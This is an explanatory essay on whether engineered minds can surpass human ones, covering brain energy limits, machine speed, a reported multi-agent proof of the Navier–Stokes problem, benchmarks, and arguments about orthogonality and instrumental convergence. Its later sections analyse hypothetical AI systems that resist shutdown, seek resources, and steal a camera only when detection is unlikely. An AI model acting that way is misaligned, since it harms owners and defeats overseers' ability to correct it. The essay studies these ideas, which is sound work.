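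The evidence supports his emphasis on the wires. Levy and Calvert's *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that the cortex uses 3.5 watts for long-distance communication and 0.1 watts for computation. In computer chips, fetching two numbers from memory can take 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026). But these figures describe existing brains and chips, and a better design might avoid this energy use. Levy and Calvert also find that neurons compute about 100 million times less efficiently than an ideal device would.

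If Cannell is right, engineers will match the brain only when conventional chips have almost stopped improving, so no large improvement in hardware can follow. He was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had estimated that the brain falls short of the physical limit by a factor of about a million.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes each of these costs:

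- A reliable bit may need more energy to *hold* it, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Only the Landauer minimum has to turn into heat.
- Nothing forces a machine to multiply with continuously varying signals. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally has a minimum cost of about 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's method needs about 6,000.
- Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for nothing.

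Cannell replied that conventional computers do turn all of that energy into heat, and that he had only ever meant conventional computers. When a commenter objected that "thermodynamic limits" suggests a much stronger claim, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

The unconventional alternative is *reversible computing*, in which a machine avoids erasing information and so isn't subject to the Landauer limit. It needs more time and more components. Wolpert says that physicists who work on this now regard it as unworkable, because other overheads cancel the savings. The Landauer limit may not apply to everything a brain does. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) points out that the limit covers the erasing of stored bits and doesn't directly constrain computing with continuously varying signals.

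Cannell's argument is therefore a forecast about engineering. It gives good reason to doubt that the next few generations of ordinary chips will be a million times more efficient than the brain. But it doesn't show that such a machine is physically impossible, which it would have to do to establish a permanent limit on what engineers can build.

### A model that puts the brain at 79 per cent

Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, calculate that the brain's computation requires at least 2.37 watts under Landauer's principle. The brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, which would make it 79 per cent efficient.

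The derivation is in an earlier version, Ma and Guo's *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025). They propose that groups of neurons store memories as repeating patterns of spikes, and they estimate that the whole brain can store 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, or about 6 × 10^19 bits. They assume that each pattern repeats every 0.05 seconds and that an arithmetic operation involves three 64-bit numbers, two going in and one coming out. This gives

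6 × 10^19 ÷ (3 × 64 × 0.05) ≈ 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second

They then charge each operation for erasing 128 bits:

6.24 × 10^18 × 128 × 2.97 × 10^−21 ≈ 2.37 watts

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is only as reliable as the storage figure, which depends on how finely the brain can distinguish one spike time from another. Ma and Guo assume it can distinguish times as little as 5.39 × 10^−44 seconds apart. This is the Planck time, which they take as the physical limit of time. They suggest that real neurons might manage between 10^−12 and 10^−18 seconds, but even 10^−18 seconds is more than 10^25 times coarser than the Planck time. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, and noise in thin fibres blurs its timing further as it travels.

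The storage figure also assumes that groups of neurons nest inside larger groups, four layers deep. Without this nesting, Ma and Guo's conservative estimate is 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, about 900 times lower. Using that number in the same formula lowers the minimum from 2.37 watts to 0.0026 watts, and the brain's calculated efficiency from 79 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

Even if the storage figure were right, the formula would require the brain to go through its entire memory 20 times a second, which nobody has observed. Ma and Guo's alternative method counts spikes instead and gives up to 1.72 × 10^18 operations a second, but only if every neuron fires 2,000 times a second, whereas neurons in the cortex typically fire a few times a second.

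Ma and Guo call their limit "merely a rough reference", yet they also present the small gap between 2.37 and 3 watts as support for their model. The model has so many adjustable assumptions that a close match is weak evidence for it.

Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, accepts the result but argues that engineers can still make chips far more efficient, which undercuts the objection from physics. The brain may have almost reached its limit, but current chips use about a billion times their own minimum energy. Even so, on this view engineers could never get much more computing out of a joule than the brain does.

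### A wasteful machine can still do more

Even if no machine ever beats the brain's efficiency, a machine could still do far more thinking by using more energy, much as a lorry burns more energy per kilometre than a horse but carries more. A data centre can connect to another power station, whereas a person can't think ten times as hard by eating ten times as much food.

One gigawatt, the output of a large power station, equals the power of

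10^9 watts ÷ 20 watts = 50 million brains

A machine a thousand times less efficient than the brain could do as much computing as 50,000 brains on that gigawatt. Cannell himself estimated that a brain-sized AI system could run on about a kilowatt, a hundred times the 10 watts he allows the brain. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost 10 cents an hour, far less than a skilled worker in a rich country earns.

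These figures compare power use, not intelligence. A machine using as much electricity as fifty million brains wouldn't be intelligent if it ran a bad program. But the brain's efficiency doesn't cap what a machine can do, and the objection from physics depends on such a cap.

The Landauer limit also doesn't determine how many operations a task needs. Multiplying 4,738 by 926 through repeated addition of 4,738 takes 925 additions. Long multiplication takes 12 single-digit multiplications and a few additions, so the same brain can get the answer with far less work. Cannell thinks the brain's methods are efficient too, and points out that people recognise what they see in at most about a hundred steps. But he calls his argument about software "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware, and accepts that brains are probably very inefficient at multiplying large numbers.

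Energy does limit how fast AI could spread or grow. Chips and power stations take time to build, so Cannell's argument still counts against an AI that becomes a million times more powerful overnight through better hardware, but much less against one that takes decades to get there.

### Do clock speeds show how fast a machine can think?

If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that machines could think vastly faster than people. Transistors, the tiny switches in a chip, can switch billions of times a second, whereas even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Suppose that reproducing one spike takes a thousand switchings, one after another. At a billion switchings a second, the machine would still be

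10^9 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 times faster

Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) objects that a single tick of a chip's clock does almost no useful work. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Each token takes about 200 large multiplications in sequence. On the chips Erdil considered, each multiplication took at least 100 millionths of a second when the chip was working efficiently, so a token took about 20 thousandths of a second, or about 28 million clock ticks.

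That works out at 50 tokens a second, or about 20 words a second by Erdil's estimate. A very good typist manages 2 words a second, so the machine was about ten times faster at writing, not 10,000 times. At multiplying large numbers, computers are at least ten billion times faster than people. How much faster a machine thinks therefore depends on the task.

One engineer replied to Erdil that a chip with a separate circuit for every connection in an AI model could run about a million times faster than the brain. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take as much silicon as roughly 310,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Erdil answered that signals would take too long to cross that much hardware, even at the speed of light, and called the proposal speculative.

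Both claims can be right, because Erdil was describing the AI systems of early 2024, while Yudkowsky and Soares say their figure concerns what is physically possible. Gwern's *LLMs can be faster* points to specialised chips that already cut the delay between tokens, and observes that no law of nature limits thought to human speed. The clock comparison is good evidence that electronic parts allow much faster thinking, but it doesn't show how fast a particular AI thinks.

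Greater speed also takes more power. Cannell's figures suggest that a brain-like machine using 10 watts at the brain's pace would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster. If it were the size of a brain, it would give off about as much heat per square centimetre of surface as today's chips, so engineers could cool it. At a million times the brain's pace, it would need 10 megawatts, and its surface would be hotter than the sun's. Nobody has built such a machine at any speed. If someone did, a gigawatt would run 100,000 of them at a thousand times human pace, and each would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. They would still have to wait for any experiments they relied on, such as a bacterial culture that takes two days to grow.

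## How could an engineered mind surpass a human one, and how far has this happened?

A machine could do far more computing than a brain and still think badly, so step 3 of the argument needs an account of what would make its thinking better. More of what people already have, such as speed or memory, would let the machine do more thinking, but to think better it would need a different architecture.

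Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages that digital minds would have, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list. Bostrom begins by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and that difference, along with some changes in wiring, explains why humans build telescopes and chimpanzees don't. Sperm whales have brains five times the size of ours but don't build telescopes, though their lack of hands may be part of the reason. Increasing a mind's size may help a great deal, but only if its architecture can use the extra capacity.

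### Speed and size

Electronic parts switch far faster than neurons fire, although we can't infer from this how fast a particular AI thinks. Speed helps most when each step of a task needs the result of the one before. A brain has time for at most about a hundred such steps in under a second. It makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once, which works well for recognising a face but badly for checking a long calculation, whereas a machine could do both well.

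Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind only 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than a month of extra thinking every year. He also describes a "speed explosion", in which researchers who run on computers design faster computers, move to them and finish the next round of research sooner. If the first round takes two years and each new computer doubles the researchers' speed, the next rounds take one year, six months and so on, and the total never reaches four years. But building the computers also takes time. If each one takes six months to build, ten rounds take about nine years.

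Fast signals also allow a bigger mind. If any two parts of a brain are to exchange a message and a reply within 10 thousandths of a second, each signal has 5 thousandths of a second to arrive. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so such a brain can be at most

120 × 0.005 = 0.6 metres

across, with a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom puts the limit for an electronic system with the same delay at 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet. Nobody needs a computer that large, but the calculation shows that signal delays wouldn't stop a data centre from working as a single unit.

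Adding processors doesn't always make a machine faster, because some work has to happen in sequence. According to Amdahl's law, if *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a job, they speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 99 per cent of a job can be shared among processors, 10,000 of them can do it only about 99 times as fast as one, because the remaining 1 per cent can't be split up. In practice, people with more processors tend to take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Sotala suggests that extra parallel power might similarly let a mind take more into account at once, as if it had a larger working memory, though it would think no faster.

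### Copies that share what they learn

A child takes two or three decades to become a productive worker, and Sotala cites an estimate that raising one in the United States costs $216,000 to $252,000 over the first 18 years. Copying a trained AI system takes only as long as copying its files, and each copy then costs only the hardware and electricity it uses. If one system learns to read X-rays, a hospital group with a thousand spare computers can run a copy on each of them the same afternoon.

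Copies might also cooperate better than people do. In a large group of people, each member is tempted to let the others do the work, because one person's effort hardly changes the result. Copies that share a goal and have no separate interests wouldn't have this temptation, though copies of a selfish mind would be selfish too. Identical copies also make identical mistakes, so consulting more of them doesn't provide an independent second opinion.

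Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, emphasizes how much copies of an AI system can learn from each other. A neural network stores its knowledge in *weights*, numbers that set the strength of the connections between its parts. Identical copies can each study different material and work out how every weight should change. The system then averages these changes and applies the result to all the copies. For example, if one of two copies calculates that a weight of 0.50 should rise by 0.04 and the other that it should fall by 0.02, the average change is +0.01, and both copies now use 0.51. After many such adjustments, each copy has learned from material that only the others have read.

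People can't do this, because every brain is wired differently and the strength of a connection in one would be meaningless in another. A teacher has to put knowledge into words, and the student has to rebuild it from them. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Zheng and Meister estimate human throughput at 10 bits a second, and dictating the weights at that rate would take about 50,000 years.

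However, machines seem to learn much less from each example than people do. By the age of 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words and speaks fluently. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, tens of thousands of times as many. This comparison slightly overstates how efficiently the child learns, since evolution had already shaped the child's brain. Hinton replies that brains and networks face opposite problems. A person has about 100 trillion connections and only two or three billion seconds to learn in, whereas a language model has to fit far more experience into far fewer connections. Even if he is right, pooling what many copies learn helps most where examples are plentiful, as with text and computer code, and helps little with a disease that only twelve people have ever had.

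### Memory and redesign

People forget, and most of what they know dies with them. A digital mind can save an exact copy of itself and restart from it after an accident. Sotala describes a similar way to deal with tiredness in an emulated human brain, by saving a copy while the worker is fresh, then deleting the running copy when it tires and restarting from the saved one. The restarted worker would not know anything the tired one had learned since the copy was saved.

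Lasting memory is also different from steady learning. A language model's weights usually stop changing when its training ends, so something useful it works out on Monday will be available to it on Tuesday only if it has saved a note. Further training can make it worse at things it used to do well.

All these advantages could belong to a human-like mind running on a computer. Changing the mind's design might produce Vinge's "strong" superhumanity, a mind that is better and not just faster. Engineers can alter one part of a program, test the new version on thousands of problems and discard it if it does worse, which nobody may do to a person. Such changes can improve performance more than faster machines do. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with better hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000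 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

An engineered mind could be designed with senses that people lack. Seeing takes an enormous amount of computation, but it feels easier than geometry because the brain has special machinery for vision and none for geometry problems. Sotala discusses a "codic cortex" that would do for computer code what the visual cortex does for light. People see a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light. A mind with a codic cortex might see just as directly that two differently written programs do the same thing.

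All this depends on how easy minds are to modify. Sotala leaves open whether general intelligence follows from a compact theory or is more like a collection of separate tricks. If it is a collection of tricks, improving it could be slow. Engineers can read every weight in a neural network but can seldom tell what a particular weight does, so they mostly improve networks by training them again.

In *Ecology of Intelligence*, the physicist Wilczek (2019) credited machines with speed, error correction, easily added senses and freedom from death, and found it almost paradoxical that they weren't doing better. But he pointed out that brains have advantages too. They use all three dimensions while chips are nearly flat, they repair themselves, and evolution has fitted human eyes, ears and muscles to the world. He thought engineers could see how to catch up on all of these. The harder gaps were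 that each neuron has thousands of connections, while a unit on a chip has perhaps a hundred, and that brains grow from cells that reproduce themselves. People also learn by acting in the world, which he thought AI was missing. He expected machines to need "decades, if not centuries" to overtake human intelligence. Seven years later, they have overtaken it in some kinds of work, though their chips still can't grow or repair themselves.

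### A century of work in 88 hours

In September 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million prizes in 2000. (An agent is an AI model that can use tools and carry out a task on its own.) The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the speed of a flow that starts smoothly can grow without bound in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called this by far the most important proof an AI model had found so far.

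According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and they reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started:

10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

A year has 8,766 hours, so this comes to about 100 years of unbroken work, or 440 years at the 2,000 hours a year of an ordinary job. Both figures are rough and probably too high, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems along the way and not all of them worked the full 88 hours.

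The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or about 41 a second each, which is close to the 50 a second that Erdil calculated for the models of early 2024. At his rate of 2.5 tokens per word, the agents' output comes to about 52 billion words, which would take a very good typist more than 800 years to type.

OpenAI copied one model to create 10,000 AI mathematicians without training each one separately. The agents pooled their findings through messages rather than by averaging their weights, the method in Hinton's argument. They sent 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens they produced, and OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas from group to group. Human research institutes share results in much the same way, but more slowly. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through, which made them all more capable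 at once.

It is hard to say how much the number of agents contributed. Nearly 100 agents had earlier solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours, or roughly seven months of unbroken work for one agent. So the model was already very capable in small groups, and nobody has reported what 10,000 copies of an older model would have achieved.

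OpenAI's researchers also helped by choosing the problems and moving agents to Navier–Stokes when the Euler result made it look promising. They had started after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. The rumours turned out to concern work on the Euler equations by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before it was released, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models.

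In Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost of the work in the "millions of dollars", which is perhaps not much for what it achieved. At 5 million dollars, an agent-hour would have cost less than 6 dollars. A system can evidently be better than people at finding a proof without being better at explaining one. The program Lean has checked this proof, but few people have learned much from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it was very difficult for people to gain any understanding from the 166-page manuscript.

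### Better at calculating than at choosing questions

One famous proof is little evidence of how widely a system's abilities extend. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from 11 areas of theoretical physics. A world expert in the right speciality could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but the team doubts that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web, at an average cost of $2.33, and 46 when it couldn't. Several times the team marked an answer wrong and then found that the mistake was in the expert's solution. The one problem Astra missed with web access required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other system solved it either.

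The models did only slightly worse without web access, which suggests that they have memorised much of the physics literature. The test also offers some evidence on whether doing more work can make up for doing it less well. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with the same software tools and web access, produced 25 times as much output as Astra but solved only 27 problems, 22 fewer than Astra. Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once, so a gap of one or two problems would mean little, but a gap this large is probably meaningful.

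These calculations had definite answers, and a physicist reaches such a calculation only after choosing a theory and a question to ask of it. In the team's experience, agents are poor at giving up on a problem that is too hard and finding an easier one that is still interesting. When they propose new problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. The team found no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics that agents had made on their own.

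Models also did poorly on a test of judgement in another field, AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two research proposals, over 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one below it. Tossing a coin for 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40 and 60 per cent, so none of the models clearly beat guessing. Experts sometimes disagree with each other, and a model might occasionally be right where they are wrong, but nothing suggests that this explains such low scores.

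AI can also surpass people at tasks with no single right answer, such as persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Physical work is harder for language models. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. This is remarkable for a system that nobody designed to control robots, but most households would find that success rate too low for a domestic helper.

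Some of these systems far exceed the best humans at particular kinds of work, though none is a superintelligence. A few years ago, many people doubted that any system would do this so soon.

### Does it matter that intelligence has no single scale?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call one mind simply smarter than another. He adds that no design can be best at everything, and that specialists will outperform a mind that does everything at each task. He also asks why humans could not already be close to the maximum. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel supports him with a "no free lunch" principle, which holds that getting better at one skill means getting worse at another.

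*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that a machine only has to be better than people at the skills that let it predict and change the world, not at everything. Brains also spend resources on things a machine can do without, such as fighting infection and keeping up with neighbours, so a machine can give up a lot before it loses anything useful. It could also avoid some trade-offs by switching between settings. For example, a program with a memory as extraordinary as Shereshevskii's could turn it down when it needed to recognise a face, which he couldn't do.

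A method of prediction or search that exploits patterns in the actual world, such as the sun rising each day and bread going stale, can beat one that doesn't at a great many tasks. Mathematicians have proved that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems (a version of the no-free-lunch principle), but that average includes a vast number of problems in which the past carries no information about the future.

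The 2026 results support Kelly's first point and count against the others. A system that excels at physics calculations but can't reliably pick the better of two research proposals has no single level of intelligence. But one general-purpose model did well in 11 areas of physics, more than any human specialist could cover, so its breadth didn't make it mediocre. It also caught experts' mistakes for a few dollars, which it should not have been able to do if people were near the maximum at such calculations. Superintelligence doesn't need a single scale, since we can compare minds task by task and count how many tasks the machine does better.

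### Does a mind depend on its culture and surroundings?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2017 that intelligence develops through a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. In his view, a gifted child who grew up without the knowledge of earlier generations would invent very little, and so would a powerful machine kept in isolation. He concluded that a bigger brain would not by itself produce a superhuman mind.

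AI systems depend on human culture, but they can get much of it from text. Astra could use physics it had memorised, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The objection is stronger for knowledge that isn't written down. People learn to ride a bicycle by practising, and researchers may learn to recognise a good question through years of work on unproductive ones. This fits the weak results in choosing research and controlling a robot, although it doesn't show that machines couldn't acquire such experience too.

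Culture also affects when discoveries are made. *It's not Intelligence*, a blog post from 2016, observes that Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine in the ancient world but lacked the metallurgy for strong boilers. Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection separately because both had studied tropical species and read Malthus. The post suggests that people may already be inventive enough to make progress almost as fast as such conditions allow. Navier–Stokes is a counterexample, at least in mathematics, because OpenAI's agents took less than a week to settle a question that had been open for about 90 years.

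### Could brains do something that digital machines can't?

A digital computer has a finite number of states, while natural quantities, such as the voltage across a cell membrane, seem to vary continuously. If thinking depends on that continuity, no digital computer can fully reproduce thinking.

Nobody has shown that thinking depends on it, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Neurons are noisy, and a difference in voltage smaller than the noise can't reliably affect what a person does next. A computer could therefore ignore such differences, much as a recording of a violin can leave out sounds no listener could hear. Wilczek argues more broadly that minds arise from matter, and that physicists know the laws of matter well enough for any engineering purpose, so an engineered thing could in principle do whatever a brain does. It might not be a digital computer, but step 3 doesn't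 require one.

The objection also matters less as digital machines become able to do more. If brains have some special power that computers lack, machines didn't need it to solve the Navier–Stokes problem or to persuade strangers to give money to charity. They might still need it for good judgement about research, where they do badly, but a lack of suitable training would explain that result equally well.

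### Diminishing returns and slow experiments

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI systems also get harder to improve, the diminishing returns that Chalmers considered may stop an intelligence explosion.

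But step 3 doesn't need an explosion, and the argument also assumes that researchers are scarce. A country needs decades to educate 18 times as many physicists, but a company can copy an AI researcher as often as its hardware allows. Chips, electricity and money would then be scarce instead. OpenAI's agents spent up to 176 times as many agent-hours on Navier–Stokes as on the Euler equations, so harder problems can use far more of these resources even when copies are plentiful.

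Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, which Amdahl's law describes. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, two of them for thinking and eight for laboratory work and trials on patients. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total to eight years, making the work only 1.25 times as fast. Better thinking could also help by choosing a drug that works the first time, but patients would still have to take it long enough to show whether it is safe.

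The most spectacular results have come in mathematics, probably partly because nobody there has to wait for an experiment. Simulation can sometimes replace experiments in other fields. For example, one problem in *TheoPhysEval* concerned air or water flowing over a flat plate, and an agent could solve the equations numerically without using a wind tunnel. This works because physicists already know the equations, but there are no known equations for calculating every side effect of a new drug.

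### Tasks with a ceiling

Some tasks have a best possible performance. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses against a careful ten-year-old would draw every game. Logic also limits what any mind can do. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing, so even a mind with a codic cortex, a built-in sense for code, would sometimes fail.

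Forecasting has a less strict limit. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately would then keep the forecast useful for about ten more doublings, or 20 days. Another 1,000-fold improvement would add another 20 days. A better mind could make better use of the measurements, but it couldn't predict the weather on a particular day next year.

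A limit on how well a task can be done prevents machines from far surpassing people only if people are already close to that limit. Chess has a limit, which is perfect play, but world champions are far enough from it that the best programs beat them easily. For most intellectual work, nobody knows where the limit is. A machine was nearly three times as effective as professionals at persuading strangers to part with their money, which shows that people were well short of the limit even in a long-established profession.

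## Does greater capability make a machine dangerous or greedy?

Machines now far exceed the best humans at some kinds of intellectual work, and at others they do no better than chance. Greater capability alone doesn't make them dangerous. A system that can settle a 90-year-old question about fluids could still be as harmless as a pocket calculator. Anyone who claims that a more capable machine is dangerous has to show that it can affect things people care about, that it will do so harmfully, and that nobody will stop it in time.

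Intelligence doesn't always bring influence. In 2015 nearly 200 public intellectuals wrote essays on machines that think. *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) collects excerpts from the 32 argumentative ones by computer scientists and software engineers. One of them, Peter Norvig, had spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution. He was pretty sure that a mind as good as a human one but a thousand times faster would have failed too. Thomas Dietterich thought it easy to limit the resources a new system may use, since engineers do this every day when they test devices.

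Norvig's example is fair, but skill does increase some kinds of influence. AI is already more persuasive than professional canvassers, and anyone who can persuade strangers to give money has some power over them. Whether a machine would use such power harmfully depends on its goals and how it pursues them.

### Intelligence and goals can vary separately

In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom named the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and a sub-goal because it helps with something else.

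On that definition the thesis is hard to deny. A route planner that can find the quickest way to the hospital can also find the quickest way to the casino. A chess program picks the move with the highest score, so reversing the sign of the scores makes it just as good at losing. The word "almost" allows for exceptions. A machine too simple to represent the tax code can't have a goal about taxes, and a machine whose only goal is to become less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long.

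The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It gives no reason to expect that engineers will build a brilliant machine with a terrible goal.

### How a strawberry could require every computer on Earth

Gathering resources is one of the sub-goals that *instrumental convergence* predicts for machines with very different final goals. Bostrom's list also includes staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent and improving technology. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an earlier version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that without special precautions even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous, because it would resist being switched off and try to gain resources without regard for anyone's safety. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless the designers counteract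 it.

Omohundro reasons about a machine that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal. If the goal is open-ended, so that the machine can always do a little better, it always has a use for more energy, money or computing power. And if the goal doesn't mention other people, the machine doesn't count taking their share as a loss.

A goal can be open-ended without looking it. Skeptic's *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* gives the example of a machine whose task is to put a single strawberry on a plate and then stop. Suppose that the machine scores 1 if the strawberry is on the plate and 0 if it isn't, so that its expected score is simply the probability of success. Its first attempt works 90 per cent of the time. Each camera it adds lets it find and correct nine out of ten of the remaining failures. With *n* cameras, the probability of success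 is

*P*(*n*) = 1 − 0.1^(*n* + 1)

which gives 0.9 with no camera, 0.99 with one, 0.999 with two and 0.9999 with three. Each camera adds less than the one before, but it always adds something, and a machine that wants only the highest possible *P* never has a reason to stop. Skeptic's version ends with the machine seizing the world's computers to simulate all the ways it might be wrong about the strawberry.

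The obvious remedy is to subtract points for each camera the machine acquires. With a penalty of 0.005 points per camera, the first is still worth buying because it adds 0.09, and so is the second, which adds 0.009. The third adds only 0.0009, so the machine stops at two. But this works only for things the designers remembered to penalize. If the machine loses no points for taking the neighbour's cameras, it still has a reason to take them.

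Researchers have considered a general penalty for large effects on the world, but have found "effect" very hard to define. Another idea is a machine that stops searching once it finds a good enough plan, say at 99 per cent. As Skeptic points out, one such plan might be to build a second machine that doesn't stop.

The example also shows how capability can turn a harmless machine into a harmful one without any change in its goal. Suppose that the machine has one camera and could steal another, which would raise its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999. If the owner catches it, the engineers will scrap it before it delivers any strawberry. With a probability *c* of getting caught, theft is worthwhile only if

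(1 − *c*) × 0.999 > 0.99

so *c* has to be below about 0.9 per cent. A clumsy machine would leave the neighbour's camera alone, and a very skilful one would take it. Engineers who had tested only the clumsy machine might conclude that it respected property.

The machine would give up every camera tomorrow if cameras stopped helping, but the neighbour has lost one all the same.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

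Alexander Turner and colleagues stated part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A *reward function* gives each state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. They measure the power of a state, roughly, by the most reward an agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

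Suppose that a machine faces two buttons. The left one switches it off for good. The right one opens a corridor with three doors, each leading to a room where the machine will then stay. Now give each of the four endings a random reward between 0 and 1. Being switched off is worth 1/2 on average. The best of *n* such numbers is worth

*n* / (*n* + 1)

on average, so the corridor is worth 3/4. Each of the four endings is equally likely to be the best one, so pressing the right button is optimal for three quarters of the reward functions. With 999 rooms it would be optimal for 99.9 per cent of them.

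The theorem is more general because it doesn't need random rewards. It applies to any reward function whose numbers are shuffled among the endings. If the options on the right include a copy of those on the left, the right-hand side will be at least as good in at least half of the shuffles. For example, four different rewards can be matched to four endings in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward is behind one of the doors.

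The proof is sound, so the dispute is about whether real machines satisfy its assumptions. One assumption is that the policy is optimal, whereas AI systems learn whatever habits their training reinforces. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli loosened this assumption in 2022, proving similar results for many imperfect ways of making decisions, as long as changing the goal can redirect the decisions. Turner has since argued that we can infer little from the theorems about the systems that training produces.

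The theorem is also about how many reward functions make seeking power optimal, and engineers don't choose reward functions at random. If they reward the machine for switching itself off when asked, then switching off is optimal however many rooms there are. "Power" here means only having many outcomes within reach, so having more of it doesn't make someone a tyrant. A person with a free afternoon has more of it than a person with a dentist's appointment.

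The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow attacks the convergence claim more directly in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a machine with randomly selected desires and works out which choices it would tend to prefer. He finds that it tends to leave less to chance, keep its present desires and choose what gives it more choices later. But he finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources, and concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support a prediction of catastrophe.

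Even a strong bias towards one plan may have little effect when there are many alternatives. If a machine has 1,000 possible plans, and the plan to seize a power station is ten times as likely to be the best as each of the others, the chance that that plan is the best is still only 10/1,009, or about 1 per cent.

One answer to Gallow is that resources often matter because they keep choices open, which is why people leave money in the bank. A bias towards having more choices may therefore often become a bias towards having more resources. Another answer is that random desires are a poor model of the goals people give machines. A random desire might be for every grain of sand to stay where it is. Builders want machines to cure diseases or win customers, and such goals require resources much more often. But builders can also put limits into the goals they choose, so we can't tell from Gallow's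 random desires or Turner's shuffled rewards how a particular machine will behave without knowing how its builders shaped its goals.

### Is greed only for animals?

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories of machines taking over project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. People want status and dominance because ancestors who had them left more descendants. A machine has no such ancestors, and Pinker argued that being smart is different from wanting something. In Bensinger's collection, the AI researcher Joscha Bach likewise traced the human desire for power to primate evolution. By contrast, another contributor, the computer designer Daniel Hillis, predicted that thinking machines would be ambitious and "hungry for power—both physical and computational".

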